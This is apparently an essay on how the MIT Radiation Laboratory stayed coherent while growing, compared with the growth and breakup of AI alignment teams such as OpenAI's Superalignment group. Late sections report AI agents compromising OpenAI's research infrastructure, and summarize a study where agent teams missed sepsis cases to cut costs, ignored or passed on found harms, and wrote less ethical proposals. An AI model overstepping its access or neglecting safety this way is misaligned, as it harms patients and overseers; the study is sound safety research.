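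In the meantime, raids on 7 and 25 December had destroyed seven more B-29s, including three damaged beyond repair. In all, the attacks killed 45 people and wounded more than 200. Installation took a month even with the highest priority, so it would have had to start by late October to finish before the raids of 27 November.

An earlier start might not have saved all eleven bombers. The Navy stationed two destroyers northwest of Saipan to give warning, but some raiders still arrived unannounced. The Army Air Forces in World War II notes that a determined attack could get past fighters and guns even when radar had alerted them. Still, the laboratory had saved time by building the set by hand, and the commanders wasted that time. A field laboratory on Saipan could have argued for installing the set but could not have ordered a mountain road built, whereas the branch in Europe worked with commanders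 who wanted its equipment.

### Plans for the Pacific

By then the laboratory had people in the Pacific, but not in one strong group. After Compton visited the region in 1944, a small research team went to Sydney to work with Australian radar scientists. As the front moved away from Australia, the team became isolated and had to withdraw. Another group worked with the Army and Navy from Hawaii. Marshall, the British Branch's first director, led the OSRD section there, which was made up mostly of technical specialists.

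In 1945 OSRD set up a Pacific Branch in Manila under Compton, with a large radar section. It included an advisory specialist group at the headquarters of the Far East Air Forces, a kind of link to commanders that had taken more than a year to develop fully in Europe. When Germany surrendered in May, most of the radar staff in Europe quickly went home, and many soon left again for Manila. They had begun preparing radar and training people for an invasion of Japan, but the branch was not yet fully operating when Japan surrendered in August.

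## How well the laboratory held together, and competing explanations

The commanders were to blame for the long delay in installing the radar on Saipan, but the laboratory was partly responsible for other disappointments. Its engineers described two of them frankly in *Military Airborne Radar Systems* (1946), a volume of the Division 14 summary report edited by the mathematician Robert Thrall. In his foreword to the National Defense Research Committee's report, Alfred Loomis recommended that volume to officers and engineers who would continue working with aircraft radar, and they needed to know what had gone wrong.

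These cases help in judging the laboratory's coherence, meaning how far its groups shared priorities, made compatible parts, avoided needless duplication and could change course together. An organization can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a laboratory that puts everyone on one project has clear priorities but few alternatives if the project fails, while one that lets every group follow its own ideas may adapt easily but duplicate a lot of work. Loran and Project Cadillac make the laboratory look coherent, but almost any large organization would look coherent if judged only on its successes.

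### A gunsight split between two NDRC divisions

The laboratory worked for years on radar to aim aircraft guns automatically, but none of it saw significant use in combat. The SCR-584, which did the same job for guns on the ground, was one of the laboratory's greatest successes. When German V-1 flying bombs attacked England in the summer of 1944, anti-aircraft guns on the coast destroyed 1,286 of them in six weeks. On the last day of the main assault, the guns shot down 68 of the 104 bombs the defenders detected.

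The airborne problem was harder. A gunner has to aim ahead of a moving target, by an angle of roughly

lead = ω × R / v

where ω is the rate at which the target's direction is changing, R is its range and v is the bullet's average speed. Suppose that a fighter 600 metres away is crossing at 100 metres a second. A bullet averaging 750 metres a second takes 0.8 seconds to get there, so the gun should point 7.6 degrees ahead. A gunner who thinks the fighter is 900 metres away will point 11.5 degrees ahead and miss by about 40 metres.

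Radar measures range very well. A gunsight has to combine that range with the target's motion, work out the lead and allow for the movement of the gunner's own aircraft. The radar and gunsight therefore need to suit each other, but different divisions of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) were responsible for them. Division 14 handled radar, while Division 7 handled gunsights and published its own volume on the problem, *Airborne Fire Control* (1946). A 1943 lecture in the archives of the National Radio Astronomy Observatory described each NDRC division as dealing with "some separate aspect" of research.

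In Thrall's volume, the laboratory's staff gave this division of responsibility as one reason for their slow progress. They also admitted that their designs had been too ambitious and said that the military agencies testing the equipment were overworked. Finally, air tactics changed, and demand fell before they had a light enough system ready. Because the staff didn't need to admit to overambitious designs, that part of their explanation is more convincing than their complaint about other organizations.

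Divided responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because responsibility was divided in the same way for the SCR-584 radar. Bell had developed the electronic gun director used with it under a contract with the section that became Division 7, and a third NDRC group had developed the proximity fuze, which made a shell explode near its target. The radar, director and fuze still worked together on the English coast.

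The ground equipment was easier to divide up, though. In Herbert Simon's terms, it was nearly decomposable, because the radar had to give the director little more than the target's position, and a truck could carry a heavy set. The airborne system was not, because its radar, sight and gun turret had to share limited weight, space and electric power, and a change to one could spoil another.

The laboratory's parts fitted together very well when its own groups were responsible for all of them, though this took some effort. Guerlac called the dependence between component and system groups "an invaluable source of stimulation and mutual education", but he reported friction between people with different temperaments and priorities. When another organization was responsible for half of a system, DuBridge and the Steering Committee could not settle disputes, although they could still have chosen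 a simpler design.

### Eagle and its backup

Eagle was a bombing radar, one of Luis Alvarez's ideas from 1942. Its antenna was 4.9 metres long and produced a beam 0.4 degrees wide, close to the width the beam formula gives for a wavelength of 3 centimetres. At 20 kilometres the beam was about 140 metres across, narrow enough to separate city blocks. The H2X beam was almost a kilometre across at that distance.

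The Army Air Forces wanted this accuracy because at the time they disliked the idea of bombing whole cities. According to AirVectors, nearly everyone at the laboratory concentrated on Eagle, but nobody knew when it would be ready. The laboratory's leaders let the physicist George Valley quietly continue with a backup, a simpler 3-centimetre radar that became H2X. Valley worried that it wasn't accurate enough, until he realized that American bombers flew in such large formations that their bombs would be scattered anyway.

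H2X led most of the American bombing of Germany in the winter of 1943–44, while Eagle arrived too late for extensive use in Europe. Eagle's first large success came about three years after Alvarez had thought of it, on the night of 6 July 1945, when B-29s equipped with it destroyed 95 per cent of the Maruzen oil refinery in Japan. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded them, called the raid his command's most successful radar bombing to date. One refinery is limited evidence, especially as it stood on the coast, where radar targets are easiest to recognize, but the radar clearly worked.

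Guerlac blamed Eagle's delay on competing priorities and doubts about its unusual antenna. This is hard to reconcile with the account that everyone was concentrating on Eagle. Perhaps the air force and the laboratory's leaders favoured it in principle while other projects got the workshops and test flights. Eagle probably also suffered in 1943, when Alvarez left and the laboratory reassigned his division to radar beacons.

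The laboratory's record on shared priorities is mixed. The Steering Committee could move many people to an emergency, as it did for Cadillac, but it was less good at protecting a promising project that was not yet urgent. By 1945 the laboratory had produced about 150 distinct radar systems, or one for every eight scientists and engineers it had at its peak. Even though some were variants of others, that was a lot of projects for one committee to rank.

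Eagle and H2X also make it harder to say what counts as needless duplication. Both were for bombing through cloud, and a manager trying to avoid duplication in 1942 might have cancelled Valley's H2X. If each radar had an even chance of being ready by the end of 1943, and their delays were unrelated, keeping both cut the risk of having neither from one in two to one in four. H2X was an inexpensive backup, and it proved worthwhile. The laboratory did duplicate work with less excuse elsewhere, as when its staff praised an invention that the Naval Research Laboratory had been using for years.

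### Why radar bombing was so inaccurate

Milton White, who headed the laboratory's airborne division, wrote in Thrall's volume that radar bombing was "notably inaccurate and much worse than it needed to have been". He estimated that crews had achieved about 2 per cent of the theoretically possible concentration of bombs.

If he meant the number of bombs per square mile around the target, 2 per cent implies that the bombs were spread over an area fifty times too large, or about seven times too wide. Half the bombs dropped with H2X fell more than about two miles from the target, so at White's theoretical best, half would have fallen within about 450 metres. This is plausible because the H2X beam was roughly 500 metres across at 10 kilometres.

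White attributed the gap to poor operator training and the lack of any way to score operators' work in combat. Crews bombing through cloud often did not know where their bombs had landed, so they could not learn from their mistakes. The laboratory's designers also struggled to learn from inaccurate raids, because they could not easily tell whether the radar, the operator or the wind had caused the error.

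The inaccuracy of radar bombing was not clearly the laboratory's fault. The air forces were responsible for training and bombing, and the British Branch had tried to help by building a trainer and a camera for the radar screen. Commanders also accepted inaccuracy in return for being able to attack at all. In the last two months of 1943, their crews dropped more bombs by H2X radar than they had dropped by visual sighting in the whole year. General James Doolittle, who took over the Eighth Air Force in January 1944, said that he was willing to send 100 planes to do the job of ten.

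The laboratory still deserves some of the blame. Its staff knew more than anybody about what the equipment could do, and they had a good instrument for scoring practice runs. The SCR-584 ground radar could follow a bomber to its release point and was easily accurate enough for the radar crew to calculate where the bomb would have fallen. I suspect nobody made scoring a priority because it involved neither a new radar nor an urgent repair.

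The American air force adopted radar scoring on a large scale after the war. *Bombing With the Beam* (Alexander, 2006) explains that it made realistic training affordable in peacetime. Crews of the new Strategic Air Command made 880 scored runs in its first year, 1946, and their bombing was still "deplorably inaccurate". Morale and maintenance standards were also low. White was probably right that crews needed scores to improve, but scores alone were not enough.

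### Changing course

The laboratory did best at changing priorities, usually by adapting what it already had. It moved from night-fighter radar to anti-submarine radar in 1941–42, and from planning for the Pacific back to Europe in December 1944. Industry could also adapt the laboratory's designs. ibiblio's *Tizard Mission introduces Airborne Radar to the U.S* reports that most of the SCR-520 night-fighter radars became SCR-517 sets for searching the sea.

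Common components made this much easier, because a pulser or receiver from a cancelled radar could be used in another. They helped less when the laboratory needed to end a project. Work on airborne fire control continued as demand for it shrank, and neither DuBridge nor the Steering Committee seems to have had a regular way of checking whether a project was still worth finishing.

### What else could explain the laboratory's success

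The laboratory might have succeeded with an ordinary organization. It had a remarkable invention, plenty of money, many of the country's best physicists, a war to win, strong industrial partners and the expectation that it would close after the war. These advantages may well explain why the laboratory as a whole achieved so much. They cannot explain why the airborne gunsight failed and the SCR-584 succeeded, because both projects had them.

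The British magnetron is the hardest competing explanation to leave out. When Bell tested it in October 1940, it produced about 15 kilowatts at 10 centimetres, seven times the output of Bell's best tube for 40 centimetres. German engineers had no such magnetron, although the historian Louis Brown judged their early radar to have been about a year ahead of America's. But Bell, General Electric and TRE all had the magnetron too, so it explains the Allied lead in microwave radar better than it explains MIT's large share of that radar.

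Money mattered mainly because it let the laboratory grow. MIT received $106.8 million in OSRD research contracts, of which about $100 million (94 per cent) was for the laboratory's radar work. Over some 8,750 person-years, that was about $11,500 per person each year. The first budget, $455,000 for about fifty people, came to $9,100 per person. Prices rose by about a quarter during the war, so the laboratory was hardly richer per head at the end than at the beginning. Its generous funding did make mistakes affordable, though, because it could pay for two bombing radars instead of having to choose the right one.

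The physicists were exceptional. Ten members of the laboratory won Nobel Prizes, including five of its first twenty staff. That count slightly overstates the physicists' strength, since it includes the economist Paul Samuelson and a Harvard professor who was only a part-time consultant, and the prizes were mostly for other work. The laboratory also kept going after it lost Alvarez, Bacher, Bainbridge and Ramsey in 1943, which is a better reason to doubt that talent explains everything. But it still had Rabi and many able younger people, so it never had to manage with an ordinary staff.

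The war gave people a reason to work long hours and to put up with decisions they disliked. It also made military officers willing to try equipment that had barely left the workshop. But the laboratory had already grown more than tenfold before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. German radar engineers were also working for a country at war, and that did not bring them into closer contact with the people who used their equipment.

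Industry's part was larger than histories of the laboratory sometimes suggest. In 1944, the peak year, American factories made $1.2 billion worth of radar. The laboratory had designed $640 million of it, and other organizations had designed the remaining $560 million. Companies and the services' own laboratories could evidently get radar into production without MIT. But they were often making older, longer-wavelength types, for which factories already had methods and test equipment, so this does not show that industry could have handled microwave radar equally well alone.

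Another explanation is that people expected the war to end, so nobody could hope for a career at the laboratory. A division head therefore had less reason to hoard people or to keep a project alive to protect his own position. I find this persuasive, but it is difficult to test at MIT because everyone there faced the same prospect, though TRE and Los Alamos offer some comparison.

### TRE and Los Alamos

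The three laboratories were similar in size, and all of them grew very quickly during the war.

| | Radiation Laboratory | TRE | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,897 people, including 1,189 scientists and engineers | Roughly 3,000 people | About 1,400 technical staff |
| Task | Many kinds of radar, and Loran | Radar and navigation, mainly for the Royal Air Force | Atomic bombs |
| Structure | Component and system divisions | Mainly by use | By discipline until August 1944, then around the main design problem |
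| Expected future | Closure after the war | Permanent government establishment | Uncertain |

TRE began as a small Air Ministry station in the 1930s, and most of the scientists who joined it in wartime also came from universities. Its director, A. P. Rowe, held Sunday meetings where junior scientists could argue with senior officers. These meetings gave TRE some of the informal contact with users that MIT had. Bowen drew on his experience of TRE when he proposed dividing the American laboratory by use.

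TRE could work just as fast. Its scientists began developing H2S, the British bombing radar, at the start of 1942, and bombers first used it over Germany at the end of January 1943, nine months before the first raid with H2X. The British had more experience of airborne radar, and they accepted the less sharp picture that a 10-centimetre wavelength gave. But TRE developed H2S without MIT's mixture of component and system divisions and without expecting to close, so neither was necessary for quick results.

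In a preface to Baxter's history, an American official called British research "fragmented into many groups", in contrast to OSRD, whose director answered to the President. This was partly true, since the British Army and Navy had separate radar laboratories. But OSRD had also divided airborne fire control between two divisions, and the official was arguing for the American arrangement.

Los Alamos faced a more abrupt change than any at MIT. Its scientists had planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal into another with a gun. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many neutrons on its own. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect.

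J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944. In August he reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. He created a division for the explosives, led by George Kistiakowsky, and another for the physics of the bomb, led by Robert Bacher, who had come from MIT. The laboratory tested the design eleven months later, on 16 July 1945.

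Los Alamos changed course much faster than MIT, which took about ten months to make anti-submarine work its top priority. However, Oppenheimer had one main product and a measurement that left him no choice, while DuBridge had dozens of products and a night-fighter radar that still worked. Los Alamos also shows that structure matters even with money, brilliant physicists and a war, because Oppenheimer still thought he had to regroup his staff before they could solve the new problem.

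Three laboratories cannot show how much each advantage contributed. Six explanations that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, and these cases cover at most three. The laboratories are also not independent, because people and ideas moved between them. All three are famous because they succeeded. Laboratories that had the same advantages but achieved little would be more informative, though few people write their histories.

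A single case can disprove a claim that something was essential, as TRE does for the mixed structure. It can also show how an arrangement worked in practice, such as how a spare pulser made it easier to switch from fighters to submarines, but it can't show that another laboratory would get the same benefit.

### Patents around Boston

A larger sample exists for OSRD's effect on the economy. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the patents that came out of OSRD's contracts. They then compared places and technologies that had received a lot of this research with those that had received little, before and after the war. The basic calculation is

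effect = (change where OSRD spent heavily) − (change where it spent little)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected invention everywhere. The remainder estimates OSRD's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. That is a strong assumption, because OSRD chose its contractors for their promise.

In Middlesex County, which includes MIT, electronics patenting grew nearly thirtyfold during the war and in 1960 was still ten times the prewar level. A large local effect is not surprising, since MIT alone received 23 per cent of the estimated $460 million that OSRD spent on research.

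But these figures measure patents in a region years later, not how well DuBridge ran his laboratory. They may also reflect the work of Harvard's laboratory for jamming enemy radar and of Raytheon, which made radar in quantity, since both were in the same county. A badly managed laboratory of the same size would also have trained thousands of people, bought equipment from local firms and left many of its engineers near Boston. If anything, the study supports the view that concentrated money has large effects of its own.

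### How far to trust the sources

Most of what is known about the laboratory's management comes from people who worked there. Guerlac, the laboratory's own historian, also helped DuBridge write the National Defense Research Committee's summary report, so the report isn't independent support for Guerlac's view that cooperation made the laboratory successful.

The report's publishers warned that its writers had worked "under great pressure" and that errors had slipped through. Some are easy to find, such as the claim that all five early-warning radars went to Europe. Alfred Loomis had no doubt that close collaboration among the many institutions explained the programme's success, but he had set up that collaboration himself, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight.

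DuBridge was judging his own work too, but he reminded readers in Henney's volume that many other centres had contributed to Allied radar. According to the foreword to the same volume, scientists should record their failures so that others do not repeat them. White and his colleagues did so in Thrall's volume, and I trust their criticisms more than anybody's praise because they were criticizing equipment they had helped to build. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy gave the public a rosier account in its 1945 booklet, which described bombers navigating "unerringly" by radar.

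The later interviews have a different bias, because they come mostly from people who stayed for years and went on to good careers. Rollefson and Tape gave theirs nearly half a century after the laboratory closed, when many of its senior members were dead. Both had been scientists. Technicians, clerks and shop workers, who made up almost 70 per cent of the workforce in August 1945, might have given a different account of how well the laboratory held together.

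## How quickly AI alignment teams have grown, and what happened to them

AI alignment teams have grown more slowly than the Radiation Laboratory did at first, and the best known of them lasted less than a year. Some team members change how a company trains its models. Others test models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them, or build tools to monitor them as they run.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have alignment teams, which can experiment on models before release. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models from several companies. Among nonprofits, METR measures what models can do, and Redwood Research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. People move between the three kinds of organization. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit called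 the Alignment Research Center, and then worked on testing models for the US government. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that across the whole field, 300 people did technical safety research in 2022 and another 100 did non-technical work, such as policy. For 2025 it estimates about 600 and 500. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

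The technical side therefore doubled in three years, growing about 26 per cent a year. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives 21 per cent. Part of the growth since 2022 may just come from better counting, if the older estimate missed some organizations.

These figures cover only organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so they miss many people inside large companies and universities. The careers charity 80,000 Hours counts them too and estimates a total of several thousand. By the narrower count, 68 organizations had 600 technical researchers between them in 2025, or about nine each. The Radiation Laboratory had 1,189 scientists and engineers at its peak, about twice as many, all under one director.

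Counts for single companies are even harder to compare. In 2026 Zico Kolter, a professor who sits on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he listed teams for guardrails, dangerous capabilities, alignment, investigations and the written rules for models' behaviour. Two years earlier a former employee had counted about 16 people at OpenAI working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. That count would probably have left out most of the 200, so the twelvefold difference is not a reliable measure of growth.

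Counting publications avoids the problem of job titles. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared the safety share of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI did better than its reputation suggests, but the margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and the companies differ in what they tend to publish.

The doubling times in the table use the same formula as the laboratory's. Google DeepMind's main team for long-term safety reported its own growth rate. The figures for the British institute are rounded minimums, so its doubling time is approximate.

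| Group | Period | Growth | Who is included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 2022–2025 | 400 to 1,100 | Technical and non-technical | 25 months |
| Technical researchers | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | Technical only | 36 months |
| Google DeepMind team | 2023 | 39 per cent | One team | 25 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | May 2024 to end of 2025 | Over 30 to over 100 | Technical staff | 11 months |
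| Radiation Laboratory | December 1940 to August 1945 | 30 to 1,189 | Scientists and engineers | 10.5 months |
| Radiation Laboratory | Mid-December 1940 to end of 1941 (12.5 months) | 36 to 450 | All employees | 3.4 months |

The British institute grew about as fast as the laboratory's scientific staff did on average, but it grew for less than half as long and reached less than a tenth of the size. The field as a whole took more than twice as long to double. Rapid growth can't explain most of what went wrong at OpenAI, because the Superalignment team there never became large.

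### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher. They drew their first members from OpenAI's existing alignment group and other teams, and advertised for more. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than all humans combined. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it with large amounts of computing power.

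OpenAI promised its alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, over four years. Without specialized chips to train and run large models, an alignment team can test its ideas only on small ones. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to that share.

One of them said that nobody had defined how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This is far below 5 per cent a year but closely matches the second reading, under which OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 without clearly breaking its promise.

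Sutskever and Leike chose the research but did not control the chips. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between resets. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

In November 2023 Sutskever, who was also on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to get it computing power. Five of them said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the beginning. If that is right, losing Sutskever made an existing shortage worse.

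The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as humans might one day have to supervise superintelligence. But one source said the lack of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

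Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company should increase its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories for controlling future ones. This was a disagreement about research, since nobody could test a superintelligence in 2024. But that disagreement doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the computing power and then refused it.

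### The reorganizations that followed

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. By late August about 16 were left. He described people as "individually giving up" while the company turned towards products, and he thought it had become harder to publish research on AGI's risks. OpenAI said it was proud of its record on safety.

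If 14 people left over eight months and nobody joined, the annual rate was about 90 departures per hundred employees. The Radiation Laboratory's rate was at most about 27. The OpenAI rate is imprecise because it relies on one former employee's estimate of a small group, but the difference is large. The departures also hurt OpenAI more than the field, because Leike and the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman both went to Anthropic.

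OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team later in 2024. According to AIChief, former member Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 but had become more like a product company. Altman had also announced a mission alignment team in September 2024. It promoted the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit everyone and, despite its name, was not a technical alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven members moved to other teams in early 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

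Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams' research. OpenAI now argues that alignment work should be tightly integrated with the rest of its research, and that releasing models gradually helps it find problems early. There is a good case for integration, because people who work beside those training a model can correct mistakes before the training ends. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much alignment work the company does, because they can't compare a separate team's headcount and budget with what the company promised.

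The Radiation Laboratory also reorganized groups when their leaders left, and Luis Alvarez's special systems division did not last long after he left. DuBridge had less reason to cut a promising radar project for something more profitable, because the laboratory had nothing to sell.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government created the institute's predecessor, a taskforce on advanced AI, in 2023 with £100 million. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced models. Hogarth recruited people from universities and AI companies, including Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later became chief scientist.

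The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by the end of 2025. In February 2025, after a change of government, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They told it to focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The institute kept its core work of testing advanced models.

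Its budget came from the Treasury, so it did not have to compete with a company's products for money. But it relied on companies' voluntary agreement to let it test their models. Companies were slow at first to give it access before release. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the public could use them.

The institute also runs The Alignment Project, which funds independent researchers. OpenAI gave it a grant and called it one of the largest funds of its kind. The company argued that its own researchers were best placed to do work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. If so, the institute can pay for more independent researchers but cannot easily give them the computing power that Superalignment lacked.

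The institute's survival is not a fair test of government against industry, because the institute mostly evaluates other people's models. That work is easier to explain to a minister than research on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. A future government could also cut the institute's budget.

### Training programmes

The laboratory hired trained physicists and taught them radar on the job. Alignment teams can hire people who already know machine learning, but few of them have done alignment research. Training programmes give them a first project and let experienced researchers see how they work before anyone offers them a permanent job.

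MATS, one of the largest programs, pairs each trainee with an established researcher for about three months. In the longer Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic researchers supervise research by people from outside the company. The program supported the study of AI teams described below, whose authors came from Harvard, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic.

If the field has 600 technical researchers and grows by 21 per cent a year, it needs about 126 more each year. If people also leave at the laboratory's rate of 27 per cent, it has to replace another 162, for a total of about 288 new researchers. A few programmes with several dozen trainees at a time could supply a large part of that total. But every trainee needs a supervisor, and an experienced researcher who supervises four people has less time for research. Programmes also can't create permanent jobs for their graduates.

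### Adding AI agents instead of people

Companies can also add research labour by using AI agents, which are models that can carry out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting its errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that until June the company's agents had worked less in total than the people in its research organization. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

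In November OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The October average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If this figure and the earlier one measure the same thing, agent labour was doubling about every 2.3 months, faster than the laboratory's workforce grew in 1941. Both figures cover OpenAI's whole research organization, including managers and support staff, not just its alignment team.

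An agent workday is worth less than a human workday. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the harder task of writing code to run models.

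Suppose that a failed attempt is worthless. The time a researcher saves by delegating a task is then, on average,

saving = p × h − c

where p is the chance of success, h the hours the task would take a person, and c the hours spent giving instructions and checking the result. For a three-hour task, p × h was about 41 minutes in March and 83 minutes in October. A researcher who needed an hour to explain and check the task would have lost time in March and saved 23 minutes in October. Checking is often the hard part of alignment research, because an experiment can run perfectly and still not show that a model is safe.

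Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". Yet in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. It is harder to show that the agents have increased output than that they are being used more. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. That effect is large, but much smaller than the growth in agents' working time at OpenAI.

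OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher that could also work on alignment, much as the Superalignment team had planned. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. The agents also create work for alignment teams. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused one type of training on its latest models intended for release while staff tightened security and monitoring.

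### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Agents that behave well alone may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, all using the same Claude model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had the records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

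The program could not keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient and also catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases. At that average, it could treat only 14 of the 100 patients, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower on average than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour in one team therefore poorly predicted its behaviour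 in another.

The researchers tried several remedies, running each version about 30 times per model. A group chat let all nine agents talk to each other, which raised the number of connected pairs from 8 to 36. The chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety.

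Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety specification that the project manager gave to everyone. On the sepsis task, averaged across models, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this combination than with the ordinary team, and 24 points higher with a single agent.

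Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem or passed it on. After the researchers adjusted for whether agents had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The written specification hardly changed these behaviours and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

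That adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, because nobody assigned those behaviours at random. But the researchers did assign the safety lead themselves, and adding one changed the agents' behaviour and the results. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

The researchers were measuring whether a team makes the choice that the same model would make alone, so a different trade-off would still count as a difference. The teams did save money by treating fewer patients, but in the sepsis task every missed case was fatal.

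In a third test, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command wrote more ethical ones. The difference between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. The study used only Claude models and never mixed them within a team, so teams that combine different models, or people and agents, may behave differently.

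## Which of the laboratory's methods could carry over to alignment teams

The safety lead that Srinivasan and colleagues added to their AI teams did much the same job as the Radiation Laboratory's project engineers, who were each responsible for a whole radar. This similarity may not make the laboratory a good model for every company that wants to expand its alignment team from, say, 20 people to 200.

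That would be an argument by analogy, with four premises:

1. The laboratory grew very fast and stayed coherent.
2. Particular practices helped to cause this.
3. Alignment teams face the same problem of growing quickly without falling apart.
4. The conditions those practices needed hold for alignment teams too.

If all four premises are true, alignment teams have good reason to try the same practices. But someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 41 per cent sure that all four are true.

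### Wartime models in the debate about AI safety

Most writers who want a wartime effort on AI safety have in mind the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is a detailed proposal. Hammond argued that the US government should make the leading AI companies collaborate on safety research, and should build data centres with no connection to outside networks. The government would train models there that were more powerful than companies could then afford, so that researchers could find out early how they go wrong. He noted that the bomb had cost $24 billion in today's money, while GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train. He admitted the analogy was imperfect. He thought existing alignment groups should help set the research priorities, or even run the project, so that it did not duplicate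 their work.

Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed spending massively on safety research instead of holding back AI's capabilities, which its author thought was politically infeasible.

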